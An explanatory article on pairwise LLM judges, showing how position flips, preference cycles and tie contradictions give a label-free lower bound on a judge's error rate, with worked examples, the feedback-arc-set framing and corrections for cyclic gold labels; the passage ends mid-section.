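# Does a Pairwise Judge's Inconsistency Set a Lower Bound on Its Error Rate?

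## What is a pairwise judge, and when are its verdicts inconsistent?

A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and says which is better, or that they tie. A person can do this, but the judge is now usually a large language model, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and three systems answer it:

- Answer A: "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it."
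- Answer B: "Ice is less dense than water."
- Answer C: "Ice floats because it is colder than the water."

The judge's prompt contains the question, two of the three answers and an instruction to pick the better one. Han and Kim (2026) used a typical version in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Their prompt left out the names of the systems that wrote the responses and asked for a brief justification, followed by a final line choosing the first response, the second response or a tie. Other researchers don't allow ties. A verdict is the judge's output on one pair of answers shown in one order. Three answers make three pairs, and each pair can be shown in two orders, so the judge can give six verdicts.

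People use judge models mostly because they can evaluate answers at scale. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that human raters apply nuanced criteria but there are never enough of them, while older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which an open-ended question often lacks. A judge model needs only a rubric in ordinary language. They estimate that GPT-6, the most expensive judge they tested, costs about $12 per thousand judgments. People use the verdicts to rank competing models, fill public leaderboards and train reward models, whose scores guide the training of other models. Yagubyan (2026) lists all three uses in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and then asks whether a judge gives the same answer when it is given the same question twice.

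### Gold labels and the error rate

To score a judge, a researcher needs a gold label for each pair, meaning the preference that will count as correct. Some benchmarks use human preferences. JudgeBench, a collection of pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labels the answer that is objectively correct. A gold label is a standard someone has chosen, and it can be wrong. For example, Han and Kim used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous systems, and each of their comparisons had only one user's vote. They acknowledge that if that user preferred the worse response, every competent judge will disagree with the label.

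The error rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the gold labels. For the ice question, suppose the gold labels are that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, and a judge returns the following verdicts.

| Shown first | Shown second | Verdict | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A |
| B | A | A | A |
| B | C | B | B |
| C | B | C | B |
| A | C | A | A |
| C | A | A | A |

One verdict in six is wrong, so the error rate is about 17%. The preference changed on one pair in three when the answers swapped places, so the flip rate is 33%. These rates are easy to compare carelessly because the error rate is a fraction of verdicts, while the flip rate is a fraction of pairs.

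Under the definition above, a tie is an error whenever the gold label is a win for either response. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *TrustJudge* and call the measure "exact match". Li and colleagues gave half credit when a reward model assigned two responses exactly equal scores. A judge that ties often will have quite different error rates under the two rules.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

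The simplest kind of inconsistency is giving different verdicts on the same prompt. Asked twice to compare A with B, with A shown first both times, the judge picks A once and B once. Language models normally choose each word by sampling from a set of probabilities, so some variation is expected. Setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero removes most of it, though Yagubyan notes that some can remain because of how hosted services batch requests and round numbers. A judge's repeat reliability is how often it gives the same verdict on a repeated prompt, and it is often high. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that replaying 493 identical requests to JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges ran ten times on each prompt in a fixed order, and the average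 rate of changed verdicts per item was between about 3% and 8%.

Yagubyan's own figure is higher, with 13.6% of verdicts on average falling outside the majority over 50 trials per question. But the order of the answers varied at random from trial to trial, so that figure mixes plain randomness with a second kind of inconsistency, the flip, in which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

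A flip happens when the judge's preference changes because the two answers swap places. In the table, the judge prefers B to C when B comes first and C to B when C comes first, though the answers themselves are the same. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that the judge is therefore wrong in at least one of the two orders, whatever the true ranking is.

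A judge can give the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated and still flip when the order of the answers is swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open-weight judges with the randomness switched off. Repeating the same prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of them, depending on the judge. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeat reliability and would flip on every pair. This is why Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, measure the stability of repeated verdicts separately from their consistency across positions.

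The usual cause is position bias, a tendency to favor one slot in the prompt. Which slot is favored can depend on the layout. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare two summaries of a news article, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Flip rates published in 2026 range from 2%, the lowest figure in Norman, Rivera and Hughes's study of 21 judges, *Reliability without Validity*, to 79% for a Gemma model in *Who Judges Matters*.

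Some of that spread comes from the judges and the difficulty of the pairs, and some from how studies count flips. Studies differ on whether to count a flip when the verdict is "B" in one order and "tie" in the other. The choice matters. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a plain question about overall preference, outright reversals fell in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders, which includes changes to and from "Equal", rose in six.

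A third kind of inconsistency is a cycle among three answers, in which the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three answers agrees with all three verdicts. Each verdict may stay the same when the comparison is repeated and when the order of the answers is swapped, so checking one pair at a time will not reveal the cycle.

A judge can produce a cycle even when it applies the same rule to every comparison and the rule seems reasonable. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, detail and clarity, and picks whichever answer wins on at least two of the three. Three answers rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on detail, and C > A > B on clarity. Then A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on detail and clarity.

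If ties are not allowed, the three pairs in a triple can come out in eight ways. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so a judge that picked each winner by a fair coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Real judges can do far better, at least on pairs where they pick the same winner in both orders. Zarei and colleagues looked only at triples in which all three pairs met this condition, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of them. In some settings, however, fewer than 130 of 800 triples qualified.

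The fourth kind involves ties. The judge says that A ties B and B ties C, but that A beats C. These verdicts don't fit a weak order (a ranking that allows ties) either, since two answers that each share a rank with B must share a rank with each other. Allowing ties raises the number of possible verdict combinations for three pairs from eight to 27, of which only 13 are weak orders. Of the other 14, two are the cycles described earlier and twelve involve at least one tie. Tie contradictions are therefore easy to produce, and Wang and colleagues report that most of the transitivity failures they found came from tie verdicts.

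Wang and colleagues' description of this pattern as a violation of rational preference seems too strong, because a judge can produce it while applying one standard throughout. If the true qualities of A, B and C are 7.8, 7.4 and 7.0, and the judge cannot detect a difference smaller than 0.5, it will call A and B a tie and B and C a tie, since each pair differs by 0.4. It will prefer A to C, which differ by 0.8. These verdicts accurately report what the judge could and could not tell apart. *TrustJudge* offers its users a similar rule, a tolerance below which the program declares a tie, and any tolerance above zero on a score difference can produce the same contradiction. Whether the two ties count as errors depends on whether the gold labels also treat small differences as ties.

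Such contradictions can also come from how researchers record verdicts. Han and Kim, like Wang and colleagues in their baseline, ask for each verdict in both orders and record a tie when the two disagree. If a judge's preference changes with the order for A against B and for B against C, but not for A against C, the data will contain two ties and a win, even though the judge never declared a tie. When a study reports contradictions among ties, it is worth checking whether the judge declared the ties or the researchers assigned them.

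### Two tools: Spearman correlation and the Bradley-Terry model

Much of the evidence on consistency and accuracy comes as a Spearman rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If no items are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

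where n is the number of items. Take five judges, ordered from the lowest flip rate to the highest, and suppose their places by error rate are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two judges are each out of place by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Han and Kim used the same statistic, Spearman correlation, to compare each judge's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.97 for the two judges closest to the human ranking, which is the value when two pairs of neighboring systems swap places, and 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna. Because Spearman correlation depends only on order, it would not change if every judge's error rate doubled. A high value can therefore indicate which judge probably makes more errors, but not how many errors any judge makes.

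The Bradley-Terry model describes how verdicts might come about. *DIAL* (2026), a study of judges and position bias, traces the model and its later extension to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959, long before language models. Each answer has a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If a is 2 and b is 1, the gap is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. Assume A really is the better answer. Then 27% of the verdicts on this pair are errors, and two independent verdicts on it will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Shrink the gap to 0.2 and A wins only 55% of the time. Now 45% of verdicts are wrong, and two verdicts disagree about half the time.

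Researchers have adapted the model to judges in two ways. *OSCAR* (2026) gives each judge a sensitivity, a number that multiplies the gap. A judge with a sensitivity of 3 facing a gap of 1 would choose the stronger answer 95% of the time, and two of its verdicts would disagree only 9% of the time. The other adaptation adds a bonus for the answer shown first. With a gap of 0.5 in A's favor and a bonus of 1, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, so swapping the order changes the verdict more often than not.

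In the version with sensitivities alone, the more consistent judge is always the more accurate one, because the model assumes that the strengths track real quality. When the model is fitted to actual verdicts, the strengths are estimated from those verdicts. If a judge reliably prefers long answers, the model will assign high strengths to long answers, including wrong ones.

### The two claims

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes two claims that connect inconsistency with error. The paper also introduced Sage, a test of judges that doesn't need labels.

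One claim is logical. Contradictory verdicts cannot all be right, so we can use them to establish a minimum number of errors without any gold labels. In the table above, the judge preferred B to C and then C to B, so even a reader who knows nothing about ice can see that at least one of the six verdicts is wrong. The claim applies to a single judge and yields a number, but it needs a proof and some assumptions about what the gold labels look like.

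The other is an empirical claim that less consistent judges are also less accurate, so inconsistency can stand in for the error rate when labels are missing. No proof could establish this, because a judge that always chose the longer answer (and called a tie when the lengths matched) would never contradict itself but could still be wrong most of the time. Testing the claim requires a group of judges and a set of gold labels, so that inconsistency can be correlated with error rate.

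## Why do contradictory verdicts force a minimum number of errors?

The proof is short. Suppose a judge gives N verdicts on a set of answers. Any ranking R of those answers implies a verdict for every comparison, so let d(R) be the number of verdicts on which the judge and the ranking differ. Now suppose the gold labels fit some ranking G. The judge's errors are the verdicts that differ from G, so there are d(G) of them. Nobody needs to know which ranking G is. It is one of the possible rankings, so it cannot be closer to the judge than the closest ranking is:

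errors = d(G) ≥ the smallest d(R) over all rankings R.

The right-hand side is the bound. It depends only on the verdicts, and dividing it by N gives a minimum error rate. Similarly, a lost walker who knows only that home is one of the villages on the map can conclude that home is at least as far away as the nearest village.

The bound holds whether the judge's errors are random or systematic, and it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. It can't be raised without more information, because the nearest ranking might be G itself, in which case the judge has made exactly the minimum number of errors. This happens in the ice example, where the bound is one error in six verdicts and one verdict was wrong.

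### Flips

If a judge picks a different answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, because the same gold label applies to both orders. Exactly one verdict is wrong if the label is a win for either answer, and both are wrong if the label is a tie. If the judge declares a win in one order and a tie in the other, at least one verdict is still wrong, because no label matches both.

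Different pairs have no verdicts in common, so these errors add up. A judge that compares P pairs in both orders and flips on a share f of them has made at least f × P errors in 2P verdicts, so

error rate ≥ f / 2.

If neither the verdicts nor the labels include ties, the error rate is exactly f/2 + w, where w is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders. We can measure f/2 by swapping the answers, but not w. For a judge that always picks the first answer, f is 1 and w is 0, so its error rate is exactly 50%.

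Feng and colleagues ran three judges in both orders on 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdict changed on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These figures include changes to and from a tie, which the rule also covers. So at least 38%, 22% and 13% of their verdicts, respectively, were wrong. This conclusion requires only that each pair has one label that stays the same when the answers swap places. The labels don't have to fit a ranking of many answers.

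A similar argument applies to repeated comparisons. If a judge compares the same two answers ten times and splits seven to three, at least three verdicts are wrong, because the label can agree with at most one side. Yagubyan found that 13.6% of verdicts fell outside the majority, so the error rate for those comparisons is at least 13.6%. This figure doesn't need halving because it is a share of verdicts, not of pairs.

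### Cycles

If a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, at least one of these verdicts is an error, because no ranking fits all three. One error can be enough to produce the cycle, since the ranking A > B > C disagrees only with the verdict that C beats A. Longer cycles also contain at least one error, for the same reason.

If a judge never declares ties, searching only the strict rankings, those without ties, is enough to find the minimum number of disagreements. A ranking that ties two answers disagrees with every verdict that picks a winner between them, so putting either answer on top can't add disagreements.

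When the judge declares ties, the bound depends on which rankings the labels could follow. Suppose the judge decides that A ties B, B ties C, and A beats C. If the labels may include ties, the bound is one, because changing a single verdict, such as calling A and C a tie, makes all three consistent. If the labels never include ties, both tie verdicts are wrong and the bound is two. Ruling out rankings in advance can raise the bound but never lower it.

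Cycles with no pair in common each contain at least one separate error, so these errors add up. But a single wrong verdict can produce all the cycles that share its pair, so counting cycles can exaggerate the number of proven errors.

### A worked example with five answers

Suppose a judge compares five answers, A to E, in both orders and never declares a tie. There are ten pairs and 20 verdicts.

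| Pair | Winner when the earlier letter comes first | Winner when the later letter comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A |
| A, C | A | A |
| A, D | A | D |
| A, E | E | E |
| B, C | B | B |
| B, D | D | D |
| B, E | B | B |
| C, D | C | C |
| C, E | C | E |
| D, E | D | D |

In the ten verdicts in the middle column, A wins three comparisons, B, C and D win two each, and E wins one. These totals determine the number of cycles of three. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. That gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 triples without a cycle. Five answers make ten triples, so the other four are cycles: A-B-E, A-C-E, A-D-E and B-C-D.

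The first three of the four cycles all depend on the verdict that E beats A, so a single error could account for all three. The totals put A at the top, E at the bottom and the other three in between. The ranking A > B > C > D > E fits that order and disagrees with only two verdicts, E over A and D over B, so the bound is at most two.

Two of the cycles have no pair in common. A-B-E uses the pairs AB, BE and AE, and B-C-D uses BC, CD and BD. Any ranking must disagree with at least one verdict in each cycle. Because the cycles share an answer, B, but no verdict, no ranking can disagree with fewer than two verdicts in total. The bound is therefore exactly two errors in ten verdicts, or 20%.

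The calculation doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. The rankings A > C > D > B > E and A > D > B > C > E also need only two changes, and each reverses a different verdict among B, C and D. All three rankings reverse the verdict that E beats A, which makes it look wrong, but it could still be right. If the gold labels follow E > A > B > C > D, it is correct and four other verdicts are wrong.

### Counting flips and cycles together

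The right-hand column of the table differs from the middle one on two pairs, A-D and C-E. Taken alone, its ten verdicts must also include at least two errors. Adding the two columns' bounds gives a valid lower bound of four errors in 20 verdicts, but the actual minimum is higher.

The two columns have the same gold labels, so the same ranking has to account for both. The rankings that need only two changes in the middle column put A first and E last, while those that need only two in the right-hand column put D first and C last, so no ranking needs only two changes in both columns.

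To count all 20 verdicts at once, separate the pairs that flip from the steady pairs, on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Any strict ranking disagrees with exactly one verdict on each flipped pair. On a steady pair, it disagrees with both verdicts or neither. If F is the number of flipped pairs, and S is the smallest number of steady pairs that a ranking has to reverse, then

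bound = F + 2S.

In the example, F is 2. The cycles A-B-E and B-C-D contain only steady pairs and have no pair in common, so S is at least 2. The ranking A > B > C > D > E reverses only two steady pairs, so S is exactly 2. The bound is therefore 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 errors in 20 verdicts, or 30%. The half-of-flips rule alone gives 10%.

Dividing the formula by the number of verdicts, 2P, gives a minimum error rate of f/2 + S/P. Half the flip rate can be added to a figure for cycles only if the cycles consist of steady pairs. Otherwise the sum can count the same error twice. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but prefers C to A in one order and A to C in the other. The verdicts in the first order form a cycle, and the verdict on A and C flips between orders. Counting one error for the cycle and one for the flip would give two, but the verdict for C over A causes both, and the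 other five verdicts all fit the ranking A > B > C.

Setting the flipped pairs aside also changes which cycles matter. When every pair has a strict verdict, any longer cycle contains three items that form a cycle themselves. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A over B and B over C. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, skipping B leaves a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated until a cycle of three appears. When some pairs are missing, there may be no verdict on A and C, and the argument fails. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a cycle of four that cannot be found by checking three items at a time.

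Flips can create the same gap. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A in both orders, while the pairs A-C and B-D flip. Every triple then contains a flipped pair. Zarei and colleagues checked only triples made of steady pairs, so their method would have no triples to check here. But F is 2 and S is 1, so at least four of the 12 verdicts are wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested ten language models for flips and cycles separately. They measured the share of pairs on which a model gave the same verdict in both orders, and the share of randomly drawn sets of five items that contained no cycle. When Mistral-7B judged which of two summaries was more coherent, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 59.9% of pairs, and 95.1% of the sets contained no cycle. At least one of the two verdicts on each flipped pair must be wrong, so at least 20% of its verdicts were wrong.

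The cycles give a much lower bound. The sets of five overlap, so one wrong verdict can affect many of them, and their errors can be averaged but not added. With one verdict per pair, a set with a cycle has at least one error in its ten verdicts. If the sets cover all pairs evenly, their average error rate equals the overall error rate. Since 4.9% of the sets contain a cycle, that rate is at least 4.9% × 10%, or about half a percent. Calculating the minimum number of errors for each set could raise this bound, since some sets may need more than one verdict changed. Still, for this model, most of the proven errors clearly come from the swap test.

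### How large can the bound be?

If a judge never declares a tie, the lower bound on its errors can't exceed half its verdicts. Each verdict agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two rankings agrees with at least half the verdicts. That ranking could be the correct one, so contradictions alone can't prove that the judge does worse than a coin toss, even if nearly all its verdicts are wrong.

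For a small number of answers the limit is lower. Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, studied tournaments, which are sets of results with one winner for every pair. Some answer must win at least half of its comparisons. We can build a ranking by putting that answer first and repeating the step with the rest. With five answers, the first one placed wins at least two comparisons against those below it, and the next three win at least two, one and one. The ranking therefore agrees with at least six of the ten verdicts, so the bound can't exceed four errors.

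Erdős and Moon also proved that the limit of one half is nearly reached when there are many answers. They counted how many sets of verdicts can lie reasonably close to at least one ranking, and showed that with many answers there are too few rankings to cover all the possible sets. Some sets must therefore be almost as far from every ranking as the limit permits, though the proof doesn't construct an example.

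### Finding the nearest ranking

With only a few answers, a computer can find the minimum number of errors by trying every ranking. Five answers have 120 strict rankings, or 541 if ties are allowed, and six have 720, or 4,683 with ties. The Sage study's TOV is one version of this minimum, computed over verdicts in both orders with ties allowed. The study has six answers per question, few enough to check every ranking easily.

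Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since 20 answers can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways. A better method builds the ranking from the top down. The number of verdicts that a newly placed answer contradicts depends on which answers are above it but not on their order, so the computer needs to store only the best result for each possible set of answers at the top. Twenty answers have about a million such sets. Each additional answer doubles that number, so this method also becomes impractical eventually.

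In graph theory, finding this minimum is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each answer is a point, and each verdict is an arrow between two points. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and the size of the smallest such set is the minimum number of errors. Reversing the arrows in that smallest set also leaves no cycles. For a tournament, the minimum is also called Slater's index, or Slater's *i*, after the psychologist Patrick Slater.

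*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2006) proved that finding the best ranking is NP-hard even when no pair is tied. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) established exactly how hard the related problem of deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some nearest ranking is. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder, even for tournaments produced by the majority votes of just seven voters, each with a perfectly consistent ranking.

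These results are for the worst case, and real verdicts often have structure that makes the search easier. Conitzer showed how to split the problem when several candidates have the same results against everyone else. In the middle column of the worked example, B, C and D all lose to A and beat E, so they can stay next to each other in a best ranking. Breaking the cycle among the three takes one change. That leaves a loop in which A beats the group, the group beats E, and E beats A. Reversing E's win over A takes one change, while breaking the loop anywhere else takes three. The total is two, as before, but we no longer have to search through 120 rankings to find it.

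If the exact bound takes too long to compute, a researcher can still prove a minimum number of errors by finding cycles with no pair in common. If a program finds 20 of them, at least 20 verdicts are wrong, though the exact bound may be higher. Quickly finding a fairly good ranking gives only a maximum for the bound. If that ranking disagrees with 40 verdicts, the bound is 40 or less, because a better ranking might disagree with only 25.

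### History of the argument

Researchers studied contradictory comparisons by human judges long before judge models existed. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, counted cycles of three, which they called circular triads, to test how consistent a person's choices were. As the worked example shows, this count is easy to compute from each item's number of wins, but it isn't a count of errors.

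Slater (1961) counted reversals instead, in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) describes his procedure as a search for the order that requires the fewest changes to the observed preferences. Slater's *i* is that minimum number of changes, and every order that achieves it is a "nearest adjoining order". The middle column of the worked example has three such orders.

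Most of this work aimed to recover a good ranking from inconsistent data, which meant reversing some of the choices. Treating the number of reversals as a minimum number of errors requires assuming that there is a correct ranking behind the choices. Maas and colleagues make this assumption explicit by positing that each pair has a fixed true choice, which the observed choice may distort, and that the true choices contain no cycles.

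They also objected to Slater's practice of giving every choice the same weight. They developed their method while working on treatment decisions for patients with cancer of the larynx, where a person might make each comparison three or five times. A choice that stays the same every time seems more trustworthy than one that changes, so their method never reverses a stable choice. If the stable choices form a cycle, the method stops, and they recommend looking at the data again. This is sensible for finding the most plausible ranking, but equal weights are right for the bound, because each wrong verdict counts as one error however consistently the judge repeats it.

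In 1959, John Kemeny introduced a measure of distance between rankings that may contain ties. *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) gives the formula as δ(R, R′) = |R \ R′| + |R′ \ R|. Each ranking is a set of statements of the form "x is at least as good as y", and the formula counts the statements that appear in only one of the two rankings. Kemeny showed that this is the only measure that meets five reasonable conditions, and Can and Storcken proved that four of them are enough. One condition is the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rankings is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, but the proof of the bound doesn't use it.

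Kemeny's distance treats ties differently from a simple count of differing verdicts. If one ranking has A above B and the other has B above A, the distance is 2. If one has A above B and the other has them tied, the distance is 1, because both rankings place A at least as high as B. Half the distance is therefore the number of errors under a rule that gives half credit for a tie. The proof works with either way of counting, but the bound and the error rate must use the same one, because a bound that counts a mistaken tie as a full error can exceed an error rate that counts it as half.

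Kemeny's measure is also the basis of a voting method that picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. Lampis describes Slater's rule as the special case that ignores margins of victory and uses only the winner of each pair. A judge that sees each pair in both orders in effect casts two votes on it. A steady pair has a margin of two and a flipped pair has a margin of zero, so the formula above multiplies S by two, and flipped pairs don't affect which ranking is nearest.

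Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the same logic to AI systems whose answers nobody can check. In their framework, if a condition P holds for a set of inputs, then a condition Q must hold for the correct outputs, whatever those are. When the model's outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, one of the two forecasts is wrong. For a pairwise judge, P might be that three comparisons involve the same three answers to the same question, and Q that the preferences don't form a cycle.

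One of their tests resembles swapping the order of two answers. In a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 0.6% of cases, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Equivalent boards have the same correct rating, so at least one of the two ratings must be off by more than 0.125. This is the half-of-flips rule applied to numbers instead of verdicts, and here the triangle inequality does prove it.

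Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for ten altered versions of each, with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Each contradiction proves only that at least one of the 11 decisions in that case is wrong. If the cases have no prompts in common, that makes at least 78 errors in 17,160 decisions, or about 0.5%. The researchers suggest that the model was fairly consistent here because the records contained so few details that it could apply a simple rule, and they note that its decisions were not necessarily correct.

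## What must be true of the labels for the bound to hold?

The proof assumed that the gold labels fit some ranking of the answers. Benchmarks often take their labels from people's votes, which can break this assumption even when every voter is consistent.

### Labels that form a cycle

Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first person's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. These are the same orders that accuracy, detail and clarity gave in the earlier example of a cycle. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century, and a loop of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle.

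If a benchmark uses the majority preference as the gold label for each pair, the labels can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A judge that matches every label gives six verdicts when each pair is shown in both orders, and any ranking of A, B, and C disagrees with at least two of them. By the bound, the judge's error rate is at least a third, even though all six verdicts match the labels.

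The remedy is to subtract the labels' own inconsistency. Let J be the judge's verdicts, L the labels, and R the ranking nearest to the labels. Wherever J differs from R, either J differs from L or L differs from R. The number of differences therefore obeys the triangle inequality:

d(J, R) ≤ d(J, L) + d(L, R).

Here d(J, L) is the number of errors. Write b(J) for the judge's bound and b(L) for the same quantity computed from the labels, which is d(L, R). The ranking R may not be the one nearest to the judge, so d(J, R) is at least b(J). Rearranging gives the corrected bound:

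errors ≥ b(J) − b(L).

In Condorcet's case both terms are 2, so the corrected bound is zero, which is the true number of errors. If the labels fit a ranking, b(L) is zero and the corrected bound equals the original one.

Swapping J and L in the same argument shows that the number of errors is also at least b(L) − b(J). A judge whose verdicts follow a ranking perfectly has b(J) = 0, so it makes at least b(L) errors, and b(L) is positive whenever the labels contain a cycle.

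Only the part of the bound that comes from cycles needs this correction. If neither the judge nor the labels use ties, a flipped pair costs exactly one error whatever its label is. With F flipped pairs, S steady pairs that the nearest ranking reverses, and S′ pairs whose labels would have to be reversed to fit a ranking,

errors ≥ F + 2 × max(0, S − S′).

In the example with five answers, F and S were both 2, so the minimum was six errors. If one label had to be reversed to remove cycles from the labels, the minimum would fall to four. It couldn't fall below two, no matter how cyclic the labels were.

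### How often are human preferences cyclic?

A user of the corrected bound has to estimate b(L), because calculating it requires the labels. One starting point is how often random votes produce a cycle. If three voters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates ways a population might divide among the six rankings, and about 6% of them led to a cycle. The risk grows with the number of answers, and if every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

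Real people agree with one another more than random voters do. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, collected at least three judgments per pair, and combined each pair's judgments by weighted majority vote. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of triples contained no cycle, compared with the 75% that coin tosses would give.

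That figure gives a rough range for b(L). Each query has 220 triples, of which about eight were cycles on average. If strict preferences contain a cycle, two items have the same number of wins, and by the earlier formula for counting cycles, reversing the preference between them removes exactly one cycle of three. The number of reversals needed to remove every cycle is therefore at most the number of cycles. Each pair belongs to only ten triples, so one reversal can remove at most ten cycles. On average, then, between one and eight of each query's 66 labels would have to change. With labels like these, the correction would lower the minimum error rate by between 2 and 12 percentage points.

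Labels with ties fit rankings much less well. When Hui and Berberich let workers call two pages equivalent, only 75% of triples fit a weak order. Among triples with at least two ties, only 32% did. A triple with exactly two ties never fits, so all three pairs must have tied in those 32%. Workers would produce this pattern if they noticed only differences above some threshold. With such labels, b(L) can be large even when people broadly agree.

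One careful person's judgments are more consistent than a crowd's. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges each compared every pair, without ties, and 99% of triples had no cycles.

For language models, the largest source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, but it ranks models, not individual answers. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in a selection of Arena models, GPT-4 won more than half of its votes against each of the others, but the full set of win rates didn't fit a total ordering. Departures from a total ordering are probably small. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that designing statistical models to capture cyclic win rates barely improved their predictions of new votes. Arena cycles are also weak evidence about cycles among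 answers, because pooling votes over many prompts can create a cycle among models even if the answers to each prompt have a clear ranking, just as pooling voters does in Condorcet's paradox.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports a cyclic component in Arena votes that is too large to be sampling noise. This component depends on the size of the majorities as well as their direction, so it can exist even when the majorities themselves don't form a cycle. In an example adapted from the paper, A beats B in 60% of votes, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths fits these percentages, because A's advantage over C would have to equal its advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. But all three majorities agree with the ranking A > B > C, so labels taken from them satisfy the bound's assumption.

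Xing shows that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes would put B above A. If a benchmark derived its labels from the fitted strengths, the labels would fit a ranking, because numbers can always be sorted, but that ranking would contradict a majority of the voters.

### Ties when the judge has to choose

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for reward models, and 102 of the prompts have several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a judge that can't declare a tie compares "red" with "green", and it picks "red" in one order and "green" in the other. Whether it has made an error depends on how the benchmark scores a judge that picks a winner when the label is a tie.

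| Scoring rule when the label is a tie | Errors on a flipped pair | Errors on a steady pair | Minimum errors from F flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "tie" is correct | 2 | 2 | F |
| A win gets half credit | 1 | 1 | F |
| Either winner is acceptable | 0 | 0 | F − T |

T is the number of pairs with tied labels. Under the first two rules, a flip always produces at least one error, so the bound holds. (If the judge declares a tie in one order and a win in the other, half credit reduces the guaranteed minimum for that pair to half an error.) Under the third rule, every flip might have happened on a tied pair.

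The third rule seems right for a judge that couldn't declare a tie, because it had to guess and either guess was equally good. If the judge could declare a tie but picked a different winner each time, it twice reported a difference that doesn't exist, so the first rule is the natural one.

When either winner is acceptable, ties weaken the evidence from cycles as well. A judge that prefers "red" to "green", "green" to "blue" and "blue" to "red" has made no errors. The minimum for flips and cycles together is

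errors ≥ F + 2S − T.

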